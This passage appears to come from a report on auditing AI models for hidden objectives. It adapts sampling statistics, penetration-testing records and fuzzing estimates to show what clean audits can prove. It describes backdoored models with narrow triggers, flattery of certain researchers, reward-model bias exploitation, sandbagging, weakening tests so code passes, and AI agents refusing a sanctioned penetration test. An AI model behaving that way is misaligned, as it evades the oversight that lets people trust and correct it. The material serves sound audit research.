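The formula does not include the size of the population. FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), an earlier British text of the same standard, describes the effect of population size on sample size as negligible for large populations. Fifty-nine clean invoices support the same 5% limit whether the company issued 4,000 or 4 million. The number of errors that could go undetected does grow with the population, from 200 in 4,000 invoices to 200,000 in 4 million.

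The confidence level describes how the test performs over many uses. If accountants applied the 59-item test to many companies whose true error rate was exactly 5%, about one company in twenty would pass. A pass does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular company's rate is below 5%, because that probability also depends on how likely a high error rate was before the test.

Finding one error in 60 items raises the 95% upper limit on the error rate from 4.9% to about 7.7%, and finding two raises it to about 10%. An accountant who planned for a clean sample and found one error can therefore no longer claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% without testing more invoices.

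### Sampling money

The method described so far, which accountants call attribute sampling, counts errors, so an invoice wrong by £5 counts the same as one wrong by £50,000. To draw a conclusion about an amount of money, accountants can use monetary-unit sampling, which treats each pound in the balance as a sampling unit.

Suppose customers owe a larger company £10 million, and the accountant can tolerate a misstatement of £500,000. That is 5% of the total, so the rule of three gives a sample of 3.0 ÷ 5% = 60 items. The accountant divides £10 million by 60 to get an interval of £166,667, picks a random starting point within the first interval, and selects every 166,667th pound from there. The accountant then examines the whole invoice containing each selected pound. An invoice for £166,667 or more is certain to be in the sample, while one for £1,000 has a 0.6% chance. If all the selected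 invoices are correct, the upper limit on overstatement is 3.0 × £166,667, or £500,000.

XRB recommends this to direct effort to the larger items, which can also reduce the sample size. The method is weaker at finding understatement. An invoice that the company recorded at a tenth of its true value has a tenth of the chance of selection it should have, and an invoice it left out has no chance.

Counting bad transcripts has the same weakness as counting bad invoices, because a plug for a dessert counts as much as a deleted backup. Monetary-unit sampling solves this for invoices because the ledger gives the value of every item in advance, but conversations have no such value. The nearest substitute is to divide them into groups by what the model could damage and sample each group separately. XRB permits an accountant to extend a group's results only to that group. Under the same rule, if 2,100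 transcripts are clean but the model had access to a company's servers in only 100 of them, the upper limit on the rate of bad transcripts among those with server access is about 3%, about twenty times the limit for all transcripts.

### Applying the formula to AI tests

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to eight public test suites for AI models. If a model gave no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the 95% upper limit would be 0.57%, or one in 174. If it gave none to the 2,100 questions in the reduced Chinese version of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, the limit would be 0.14%, or one in 701.

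The same equation gives the chance that a model with a known harm rate produces no harmful answers in a test, which Kaur calls the false-certification probability.

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
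| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that does harm once in 10,000 prompts would pass a 2,100-prompt test four times out of five. The harm rates in the table are assumptions, because few developers publish measured rates.

Kaur still sees some value in such tests. For judging whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts is about 1.4 times as strong as evidence as a single harmful answer would be. For judging between 0.1% and 0.05%, the single harmful answer is 1.7 times as strong. If the higher rate is below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts could not halve the odds that the model has that rate rather than half of it. Kaur recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence for harms that may be that rare.

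All of this depends on the unit counted, as it does with invoices. Kaur takes an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, which reported four failures on 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted failures by prompt. The failure rate for prompts is therefore 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual answers, and nobody can calculate the failure rate for answers from the published figures.

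### When transcripts resemble one another

The formula is valid only if the items are drawn independently. In the trial by Treutlein and colleagues, about 2,100 transcripts came from about 700 starting instructions, roughly three from each. If an audit of that size found nothing, and transcripts from the same instruction always turned out the same way, the auditor would have only 700 independent results. The upper limit would then be 0.43% instead of 0.14%.

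The truth is probably in between, and the standard correction is to divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With three transcripts per instruction, a correlation of 0.5 would halve the 2,100 transcripts to 1,050, for a limit of 0.29%. Kaur cautions against putting this reduced number into the exact formula, because the correction is an approximation for a different purpose. She recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from cluster to cluster. For the same cluster size and correlation, that model gives about 0.23%. An auditor who can't estimate the correlation can report the limit for 700, which is the safe choice if the instructions themselves are independent.

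The transcripts may not be independent. If an auditor had written 700 instructions as variations on 50 themes, and the model reacted only to the theme, 2,100 clean transcripts would count as only 50 independent tests. The upper limit on the error rate would then be 5.8% at 95% confidence.

Repeating a prompt is also useful. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, argues that conventional benchmarks ask each question too few times. Models with similar scores after three attempts at each of about 90 prompts could have quite different failure rates after many more. The extra attempts tell the auditor more about those prompts but nothing about untested ones. Broadwater treats repeated answers as independent but notes that if they are correlated, the calculated uncertainty will be too small.

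In the extreme case, a human expert sends a model a hundred messages, shaping each one in response to the last answer, and Kaur counts them all as one trial. With *n* = 1, the formula gives an upper limit of 95%, which is too high to be useful. The expert may well have learned a great deal, but the formula cannot measure it.

### Why the limit does not reach hidden objectives

An accountant can sample from a company's list of invoices, but nobody has a list of the situations a model will encounter. The auditor can instead sample from the output of a scenario-writing tool, but the upper limit then applies to that output and not to the model's future use. Kaur gives the example of a behaviour that occurs only in situations that almost never come up in the test but almost always come up in real use. Without some assumption connecting the test to real use, a clean test puts no limit on how often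 the behaviour occurs in use.

Kaur also used software that scores the similarity of texts to measure how far benchmark prompts can be from real use. Prompts within two well-known benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to 9,089 real user messages. A random draw from a benchmark therefore has little in common with a random draw from daily use. The comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble what attackers send, because the real messages came from ordinary users.

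A developer whose model is already in use could sample real conversations, with users' permission, and come much closer to the accountant's position. The limit would cover past use but not a new product, and an auditor who examines a model before release has no real conversations to sample.

Even with a perfect list, triggers would remain a problem. One AuditBench model gives only praise to researchers from Anthropic. If one conversation in 10,000 involves such a researcher, a random sample of 2,100 conversations would miss every one of those conversations 81% of the time. With 30,000 clean conversations, the auditor could truthfully report a rate below 0.01%, but because the trigger is rare, the model might still flatter every Anthropic researcher who uses it.

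The auditor can respond by guessing at triggers and sampling within each. Bringing the upper limit down to 1% takes 299 clean transcripts per trigger, so a list of 100 possible triggers needs 29,900. Automated tools make this practical, and the result is a useful claim about each trigger on the list, but not about triggers the auditor didn't think of.

The grader who reads the transcripts, whether human or model, may also fail to recognise the behaviour, just as an accountant may accept a forged signature. If the grader recognises only half of the bad transcripts, the true upper limit is twice the calculated one, so 0.14% becomes 0.29%. If it recognises one in five, the limit is 0.71%. The practice model's explanation that chocolate adds depth of flavour would probably look harmless to most graders, and if a grader never recognises a behaviour, no sample size gives any limit on how often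 it occurs. An auditor can make this adjustment only after measuring how often the grader recognises transcripts known to be bad.

The rate at which a model misbehaves is not the same as the probability that it has a hidden objective. Showing that a model misbehaves in at most 0.14% of transcripts does not show that there is at most a 0.14% chance it has a hidden objective, because a model with such an objective might act on it only once a year. Misbehaviour in 1% of conversations could also come from incompetence rather than a hidden objective. Estimating the probability of a hidden objective from the sample also requires a detection rate and a prior.

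### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

A product that handles a million conversations a day could misbehave about 1,400 times daily and stay within a 0.14% limit. More testing adds confidence only slowly, as the software-reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993. If a tester starts with no idea how often a program fails, and the program then runs for a period without failing, the chance that it will run for another period of the same length without failing is only about one half. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, the probability of *n* more clean trials after *n* clean trials is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which for 2,100 trials is 50.01%. Testing alone therefore cannot give much confidence about a period of use far longer than the test.

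Several groups have looked for ways around this by extracting more from each test than a pass or a fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Two prompts may both get safe answers in a test, even though one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a harmful answer and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. The researchers measured this probability, *p*, for each test prompt, ranked the prompts by it, and converted each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). When they plotted the highest scores against the logarithm of the number of prompts, the points fell roughly on a straight line. By fitting a line to the ten highest scores and extending it, they could forecast how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set was to get a harmful answer.

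They tested this on requests for dangerous chemicals and biological agents, fitting the forecast on 100 to 1,000 prompts and checking it on 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make the model look safer than it is.

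A second experiment is closer to an audit for hidden objectives. The researchers gave a model many different instructions about its role, such as health assistant or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability of a bad choice with an average error of 0.05. The average error rose to 0.14 when no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is the situation of an auditor with a clean result.

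The forecasts are valid only if the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts the model receives in use, which Jones and colleagues assume throughout. They also depend on a gradual progression from mild cases to severe ones. A behaviour with a narrow trigger might be almost impossible on every prompt without the trigger and very likely on every prompt with it. The ten highest scores in a test without the trigger would then give no sign of the risk.

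Measuring the probabilities takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) supports doing it with results from 313 harmful requests put to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

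To avoid generating 10,000 answers every time, the researchers altered the model's activations so that it misbehaved more often. They sampled from this altered version, then weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the altered model gives harmful answers half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's rate is about one in 10,000. This method, called importance sampling, matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

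The same method showed how much a rate depends on wording. Another model rephrased each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer went from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. An upper limit calculated for one phrasing is therefore unreliable for another.

The main obstacle in a hidden-objective audit is that the auditor has to know which behaviour to push the altered model towards. Angell and colleagues could use examples of harmful answers, but an auditor looking for an unknown objective has none. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers acknowledge that a capable enough model might misbehave in ways that the judge misses. The method would suit a narrow claim like the one about Acme Coder better than a search for any hidden objective.

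*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a guaranteed lower bound, rather than an estimate, on the probability that a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully. A clean result needs an upper bound instead. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its possible answers form a tree, and the probability of each branch is the product of the probabilities along it. The method searches for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. The total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, so any total above zero proves that the model can produce one.

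In one experiment, the budget was 1,000 tokens, enough for about a dozen short answers from Phi-4. Ordinary sampling found nothing harmful and gave an upper limit of about 26% on the rate of harmful answers. The search, at the setting that made the model's answers most varied, proved a lower bound of about two in 100 trillion. The true rate could be anywhere between the two. A lower bound above zero refutes the claim that a model never does something, so the search is useful to an auditor who suspects a problem. If the search finds nothing, the lower bound is zero, which is true of every model and supports no conclusion.

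Some harmful behaviour takes several steps. To steal data, a model might have to find a password, switch off the logging and then send the files. An auditor can test each step separately by starting the model from a prepared position, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what it means if the model fails every time. In the paper's example, the model fails ten times at each of four steps. The goal is to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the model has at most a 1% chance of completing all four steps within a given number of attempts, counting each try at a single step as one attempt.

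The number of attempts for which the forty failures support the 1% claim depends on what happens after a failure. If every failure sends the model back to the start, they support the claim for up to 169 attempts. If the model keeps the steps it has already completed, they support it for only 10. In the least favourable case consistent with the record, the model has a success rate of about 8.8% at every step. Four successes in a row then have a probability of about six in 100,000, but four successes spread over many attempts are much more likely. A report of "ten failures at each step" is therefore incomplete unless it also describes what happens after a failure.

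The calculation also depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the model's chance of success at each step in real use, whatever has happened before, is no higher than it was in the test. Their audit does not test this. The assumption may be reasonable for an ordinary limit on ability if the test conditions were generous. For a hidden objective, it is the weakest part of the calculation, because a model that held back could fail a step ten times in the test and then succeed on its first attempt in real use.

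## Recording scope and effort, as penetration testers do

The sampling formula barely accounts for the skill of a person who adapts each message to the last answer, and most penetration testing is adaptive in this way. Testers try something, watch how the system reacts and choose the next move. They record what they were allowed to attack, what access they had, what they tried and for how long, but they don't calculate an upper limit at the end. An auditor looking for hidden objectives can copy much of this practice.

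### What testers agree, log and report

Before a test starts, the client and the testers sign a document called the rules of engagement. The template from Scarfone and colleagues covers the people on both sides, the dates and hours of testing, the equipment, and what the testers may and may not do. It also has sections for assumptions and limitations, and for an "exclude list" of systems the testers must leave alone. For the online shop in the earlier example, the rules might allow attacks on the website between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. and exclude the warehouse software, because a crash there would stop deliveries.

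The rules also set how much the testers know at the start. In an outsider scenario, they get little more than a range of network addresses and must find the rest from public sources. In an insider scenario, they start inside the network with roughly what an ordinary employee would have. A clean result from an outsider test is therefore weak evidence that the network would withstand an attack by a disgruntled employee.

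Testers keep a log during the test. Scarfone and colleagues want each entry to give at least the date and time, the tester's name, the machine used, the target, the tool, the command and any comments. The client can use the log to tell the testers' activity apart from a real attack in the same week, and the testers can use it to show that they didn't cause an unrelated crash. When the test finds nothing, the failed attempts in the log are the main evidence of what the testers did. For tests that try to trick staff into giving away information, Scarfone and colleagues ask testers to report unsuccessful tactics as well as successful ones, which would be a good rule for every other method too.

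Intigriti, a firm that arranges penetration tests, published *Letter of Attestation* (2024) as a sample report for an invented company. It lists the assets in scope (four web domains and an Android app), the dates (1 to 25 September 2024), the effort (80 hours) and the access (no source code). It also lists the common types of weakness that testers look for, taken from the catalogues of the non-profit OWASP. The findings are ordered by severity and scored out of ten. The most serious, at 9.8, allows a user with viewing rights to become an administrator.

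In a clean report the findings section would be empty, and the reader would have to rely on the other sections. In this sample report, those sections give little detail. The report gives a single total of 80 hours for five assets, so the reader can't tell whether the Android app got forty of them or two.

The payment-card industry's guidance on penetration testing calls for a statement of limitations, such as restricted testing hours, and a narrative of how the test went. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard, written by practitioners, calls for a summary for managers and a separate technical report that describes the test stage by stage. Under TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for testing financial firms, specialists first study which attackers are likely to target the firm, and the testers then imitate those attackers on its live systems. The Bank of England's CBEST scheme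 works similarly.

Contracts and reports usually add a disclaimer. The security company Armor states in its *Penetration Testing Supplemental Terms and Conditions* (2022) that its reports "relate specifically to the agreed scope of review" and describe the systems only as they were when it issued the report. The customer acknowledges that no assessment "will be able to detect all vulnerabilities" and that later changes may create new ones. The NCSC warns that a test can only show that systems were not vulnerable to known problems on the day of the test. These statements are true, but they don't help a reader tell a thorough test from a careless one, because a firm can attach the same disclaimer to both.

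A penetration test report is more helpful when it records how the test was done. *Misinterpreted*, a blog post by the testing firm Include Security, describes clients who want "a clean report" to show their own customers. It lists several reasons a test may find little: a narrow scope, a week's budget for a very large application, no source code, missing test accounts for some types of user, new code deployed halfway through, or weak testers. Include Security sells testing, so it has an interest in discouraging cheap tests. But if the report records the conditions of the test, a reader can check all of these reasons except weak testers.

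### Why testers do not put a number on what remains

Accountants can sample from a list of invoices, but nobody has a list of all possible attacks on an online shop. Even if such a list existed, a random sample from it would not represent the danger, because attackers look for an attack that works, even if only one in a million would.

Attackers can also change their methods in response to the defences, so a failure rate measured against last week's attempts doesn't carry over to later ones. If the shop's front page is secure, they try to trick the staff. If a researcher publishes a new weakness in the shop's software the day after the test, attackers can use it the day after that.

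A successful break-in proves that a system is weak, but a failed attempt proves only that this attempt failed. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) that since no observation can establish that a system is secure, no observation can refute the claim that a particular measure is necessary for security. Suppose a consultant tells a firm that it must change every password each month, and the firm ignores the advice and nobody breaks in. The consultant can always reply that the break-in is still to come. New attacks can therefore justify adding security measures, but a lack of break-ins can never justify dropping one.

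One reply is that the argument applies only to claims about security in general. A test can disprove a claim that specifies the attacker, the access and the time, such as "two experienced testers with an employee's account will not reach the customer database within ten days." Another reply is that comparisons between groups can provide evidence. If a thousand firms that change passwords monthly suffer as many thefts as a thousand similar firms that don't, that is evidence against the advice, though it doesn't prove that the advice would never have helped anyone. Both replies replace the general claim with a narrower one, as the rewritten claim about Acme Coder did.

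In a hidden-objective audit, a positive result is uncertain too. A penetration tester who breaks in has shown that the system can be breached, but a model that weakens a test to make its own code pass may just have coded badly. Auditors will therefore finish some clean audits with a few odd transcripts that they judged innocent, and they should include those transcripts in the record.

### How much testers differ

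Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten security professionals to test the same live university network of about 8,000 machines. They asked each person to spend at least ten hours on it. Each tester made between 3 and 13 valid findings, and together they found 49 different flaws. Most testers found the same two flaws, but most of the others were found by only one or two people each. The time testers spent actively typing did not correlate with their success.

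The average tester found about 7 of the 49 flaws, or 14%, and the network may have had others that nobody found. All ten testers found at least one critical flaw, so a single tester could reliably show that this network had serious problems, but not whether it had any particular one. A hidden-objective audit is often more like looking for a particular flaw, because a model may have only one objective to find. Lin and colleagues' scoring rewarded technically complex exploits over easy ones, so some testers may have skipped flaws that they would have reported to a paying client.

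Reading source code for flaws gives similarly uneven results. In one study from *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, 30 hired reviewers examined the same small web application, which had seven known flaws. None of them found all seven. Their effectiveness was low overall and varied significantly, and neither experience nor education predicted who would do well. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a reviewer who raises no false alarms may just be reporting very little.

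A client usually hires one team, so a clean result depends partly on who did the work. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), which compares testing methods, used a whole class of graduate students to measure efficiency because one unusually strong or weak participant could have biased the result.

Hiring more people does not help with blind spots they all share. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) cites interviews in which professional testers said they never look for previously unknown flaws when they attack company networks, because they don't have time. Ten such teams could all report a clean result on a network with such a flaw.

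Testers also can't easily work out how much they miss, since that requires knowing how many flaws there were. *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning* (2021) notes that no single technique finds every type of flaw, so it is unclear how anyone could build a test system with a complete list of its flaws. Researchers who study hidden objectives can more easily work out how much they miss, because they can use planted objectives.

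Lin and colleagues also ran several AI agents on the university network. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while still mapping the network, so none of the three made any findings. OpenAI's Codex reported that it was finished in under 20 minutes. A table listing only "AI agent: 0 findings" would make a refusal look like a clean result. Hidden-objective audits increasingly use AI models as auditors, so their records need to show how many runs the auditor model refused, abandoned or cut short.

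### Naming the attacker: Common Criteria

Some security evaluators do make a graded claim about any remaining vulnerabilities. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT products such as firewalls, they state how strong an attacker the product can resist. They search for possible ways to attack the product and score each by the effort it would take. The table applies the points from version 3.1 of the evaluation manual to an invented attack on a firewall.

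| Factor | Range of points | Invented attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several kinds of expert) | One proficient person | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical secrets) | Documents that the maker shares under a confidentiality agreement | 3 |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | Easy | 1 |
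| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built devices) | Ordinary computer | 0 |
| Total | | | 11 |

A total of 10 to 13 means the attack requires "enhanced-basic" strength. If this is the easiest attack on the firewall, the firewall resists attackers of "basic" strength but no stronger ones. To earn the top rating, a product must have no practical attack that scores below 25.

The method assumes that the evaluators have thought of the easiest attack. Committees chose the points by judgement, so a score of 22 does not mean twice as safe as 11. The score also does not show how many attackers of each strength exist, and it can fall suddenly. If someone publishes a program that automates the three-week attack, a layman can carry it out in an afternoon.

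A statement that "any remaining hidden objective would take more than twenty person-days to find" would be weaker evidence of safety than a similar statement about security flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw before using it, so an evaluator who searches hard and finds nothing has learned something about the attacker's chances. But a model that has a hidden objective can act on it as soon as the right situation arises, however hard the objective is for an auditor to discover. The Common Criteria's factors are still useful to AI auditors as headings for recording effort.

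### Estimating the chance of a further discovery

Fuzzing automatically tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes and other faults. It often finds none. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, mentions an argument by the software researchers Hamlet and Taylor that however long fuzzing runs without finding a fault, it doesn't justify any confidence that the program has no vulnerability. He answers it with a method from ecology, where researchers catch some of the insects in a forest and estimate from them how many species they haven't seen.

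The simplest version uses a formula that Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised while they were breaking German naval codes, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs and recorded which path each one took through the program's code. Exactly 40 paths were taken by a single input. Any one of those 40 inputs would have revealed a new path if it had come last, so the chance that the next input reveals a new path is about 40 in a million:

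> chance of something new ≈ number of paths seen exactly once ÷ number of inputs

A flaw also counts as a discovery if the fuzzer's checks can recognise it. If the fuzzer has found no flaws so far, the first one would be a new discovery, so the chance that the next input exposes a flaw is at most about 40 in a million.

If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give a lower figure, about 3 in a million at 95% confidence, but it would give the same figure for every clean run of a million inputs. The discovery estimate distinguishes a program whose behaviour the fuzzer has nearly exhausted from one that is still showing new behaviour. A tester can also use it to forecast how much more fuzzing is needed to reach a chosen threshold, such as the one in a million used as an example in slides from the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. Böhme tested several such estimates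 on six open-source programs, with a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing, and found that they had reasonably little bias and became more accurate as the runs got longer.

The estimate applies only to the next input from the same fuzzer, and only to faults that the checks can detect. It does not cover an input that the fuzzer would never generate, such as one written by a person who has read the code.

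Modern fuzzers create a further difficulty because they build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) point out in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the chance of finding a particular error therefore rises during the run, so an estimate based on the earlier part can be too low. They developed estimators that allow for this.

Another weakness of the older estimate made testers too cautious. It treats parts of a program as independent, although a line inside a conditional block can run only when its condition is met. Lee and Böhme found in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that a tester using the older formula would fuzz seven times longer before deciding to stop than a tester using theirs.

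The same reasoning applies to human testers. In the tallies Lin and colleagues published, the ten professionals made 69 valid findings, covering 49 flaws. Most of the group found the same two flaws, which accounts for at least 12 findings. That leaves at most 57 findings for the other 47 flaws, so at least 37 of those flaws had only one finder, an average of at least 3.7 per tester. An eleventh tester of similar skill would probably have found about four new ones.

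A hidden-objective audit can use this idea even when it finds no flaws to count. Two or more auditors can work separately, each listing every odd behaviour they notice, including harmless ones. If their lists barely overlap, there are probably many more behaviours that none of them has seen. If the lists match closely, the auditors have seen most of what people like them would notice using those methods. Auditors can make a similar estimate from automated transcripts by sorting them into kinds of behaviour and counting the kinds that appear only once.

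This check works only if the hidden objective would look odd to someone. The practice model's habit of adding chocolate to recipes would probably have been classed as "cooking advice" and left out of any count of rare behaviours.

### Fields for a hidden-objective audit

The following record adapts the testers' headings to AI models. Most of it takes little effort to keep if the auditors start on the first day, and much of it cannot be reconstructed later.

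| Field | What to record | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact checkpoint (saved version), with a digital fingerprint of its files if possible | Whether customers use the model that the auditors examined |
| Configuration | System prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), tools, filters | Whether the tests resembled the product |
| Time and people | Dates, person-hours for each method, each person's relevant experience | Whether a method got forty hours or two |
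| Compute | Amount of text generated by the auditor, target and judge models, plus computing time for work on the model's internals | How far the automated search went |
| Transcripts | Number generated, number of separate starting instructions, number that a person read, number refused, lost or cut short | How many tests really count |
| Access | Full, partial or none, listed separately for chat, prefilling, written reasoning, activations, weights and training data | Which methods were possible at all |
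| Methods and tools | Versions, settings, and the instructions given to auditor and judge models | Whether someone else could repeat the work |
| Search targets | The behaviours and triggers that the auditors looked for | What the clean result covers |
| Leads | Each suspicious result, what the auditors did about it and why they dropped it | Whether they explained away evidence |
| Outside limits | Systems the developer excluded, deadlines it set, requests it refused, changes it made during the audit | How much the developer shaped the result |
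| Not tried | Known methods, settings and triggers that the auditors left out, with reasons | Where another auditor should start |

A single total in the transcripts row would be misleading, because transcripts from the same starting instruction may all be alike. The number of transcripts a person read may also be more informative than the number generated, since close reading exposed the saboteurs in the trial by Treutlein and colleagues.

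The "outside limits" row covers a problem that penetration testers know well. Scarfone and colleagues warn that administrators sometimes tighten security settings just before a test and loosen them afterwards, and recommend occasional unannounced tests of a company's systems. An AI developer could do something similar, perhaps innocently, by giving the auditors a version of the product with stricter filters than customers get. If the developer has agreed to give access to several checkpoints, an auditor can get a benefit similar to that of an unannounced test by choosing one without telling the developer in advance.

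The last row is the hardest to fill in, because the list of things that nobody tried is endless. Sorting the omissions by cause makes it manageable. Some things the developer ruled out, some were impossible with the access available, some the auditors planned but ran out of time for, and some they judged not worth doing. Here is how the row might read for Acme Coder:

> Acme did not give us access to the training data, so we did not search it. We planned to test 40 possible triggers and tested 25; Annex C lists the other 15. We did not test conversations in languages other than English. We had access to the model's activations but did not use them, because nobody on the team had the necessary experience.

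Penetration testers can compare their work with shared catalogues such as OWASP's, which makes gaps easy to see. AI auditors have no agreed catalogue, but the 14 types of planted behaviour in AuditBench could serve as a temporary one. An auditor could then report having looked for nine of them and name the other five.

Only some readers should get the full record. Scarfone and colleagues treat test data as sensitive because it shows an attacker where to look, and they suggest separate reports for separate audiences. In an AI audit, the list of triggers needs particular care, because a developer that trained its next model to behave well on exactly those triggers would make the same tests useless, perhaps without meaning to. One solution is to publish the counts and categories, and show the triggers only to a regulator or a second auditor.

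### Why effort does not measure detection

Even a long record leaves the reader to judge how strong the evidence is, as a report on agreed-upon procedures does. The studies of testers suggest that effort is a poor basis for that judgement, since neither active time nor experience predicted who would find the flaws. A developer that wants a reassuring report can also pay for more hours without changing the methods.

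The choice of method can matter far more than the amount of work. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, one extra tool greatly improved the AI investigator's detection rate, but a record of only the number of runs wouldn't show whether the investigator had that tool. More hours don't help with a method that can't reveal the objective at all, such as searching the training documents for chocolate recipes.

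A reader who doesn't know any detection rate can use the record only to identify the audit's limits. If the auditors never looked at the training data, they can't have found an objective by searching it. If every test was in English, the audit is very weak evidence about a behaviour that only a Finnish prompt sets off. These limits can be enough to reject an overconfident claim.

To learn whether an audit would have found a hidden objective, someone has to repeat it on a model whose hidden objective they know, with the same hours, access, tools and instructions. They can only do this if the auditors recorded their work in detail.

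## Measuring how often the audit misses

Financial auditors rarely find out how often they miss something. They cannot plant a false invoice in a client's books to test the audit team, and they usually learn of a miss only when the company corrects its accounts or collapses. Hidden-objective audits are easier to check because researchers can plant objectives in some models, mix them with ordinary ones, and have an auditor examine them all without knowing which are which. The researchers can then calculate how often the audit procedure detects a planted objective and how often it raises a false alarm.

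### Designing the test

The researchers first have to decide how to plant the objective. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods. In one, they trained a model on 6,000 conversations, half showing the behaviour and half ordinary chat. In the other, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which it had shown the behaviour. Models trained one way were harder to audit than models trained the other way, so a test that uses only one method can give a misleading miss rate.

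Planting a hidden behaviour in a model sometimes fails, and an auditor who then finds nothing hasn't missed anything. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 AuditBench models, using criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. Testing on the trigger prompts is sensible because it removes models in which planting failed but keeps those that misbehave only in rare situations.

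The test also needs ordinary models, because without them an auditor who calls every model suspicious gets a perfect score. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), researchers trained a model to write insecure code when it inferred that it was working alongside other AI agents. They then gave an AI auditor 36 unlabelled samples of the model's output and asked whether the model had a hidden rule of this kind. The auditor answered yes in all ten runs, but it also answered yes in nine of ten runs for a clean model. The 100% detection rate therefore meant almost nothing, although the auditor did better when scored on naming the right trigger. An experiment with one backdoored model and one clean one can't supply general rates, but it shows why a report should never give a detection rate alone. The audit protocol in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) likewise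 requires a false-alarm figure beside the detection figure wherever someone has measured the auditor.

Blinding means that the people who plant the objectives share no information with the auditors, not even how many of the models have a planted objective. Anthropic kept the two groups apart with an information barrier when it tested its practice model. The AuditBench investigator was only partly blind, because it was told that there was something to find.

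Finally, the researchers have to decide in advance what counts as a detection. AuditBench's rule is lenient: the investigator submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right. *Distill to Detect* (2026) uses a stricter rule. An AI investigator examines each model in 30 separate sessions, and a session succeeds only if the final report names the exact planted preference, such as a liking for owls. A report that the model seems biased counts as a failure. Even in this test, the investigator knows it is looking for some kind of preference.

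The right rule for counting a miss depends on the claim the audit will make. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe what its training taught it, and tried it on a replica of Anthropic's practice model. With the add-on, the model described 16 of the 52 reward-model biases, compared with two without it, but it never stated that it was trying to score well with reward models. That is a partial success if the audit makes a narrow claim about named behaviours, but a miss if the claim is about hidden objectives.

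### Four teams, one model

The first blind test of this kind used the practice model. Anthropic trained it to exploit 47 of the 52 biases and held out the other five. The model exploited those five too, so the researchers could be fairly confident that it had a general objective and not just a set of separately learned behaviors.

Four teams investigated the model. After a period of open-ended work, each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behaviour to the reward-model biases and identify them all. The three teams with a representative sample of the training data succeeded. One researcher on the fastest team found the crucial documents in 90 minutes by searching the model's internal features. The fourth team had no training data and failed.

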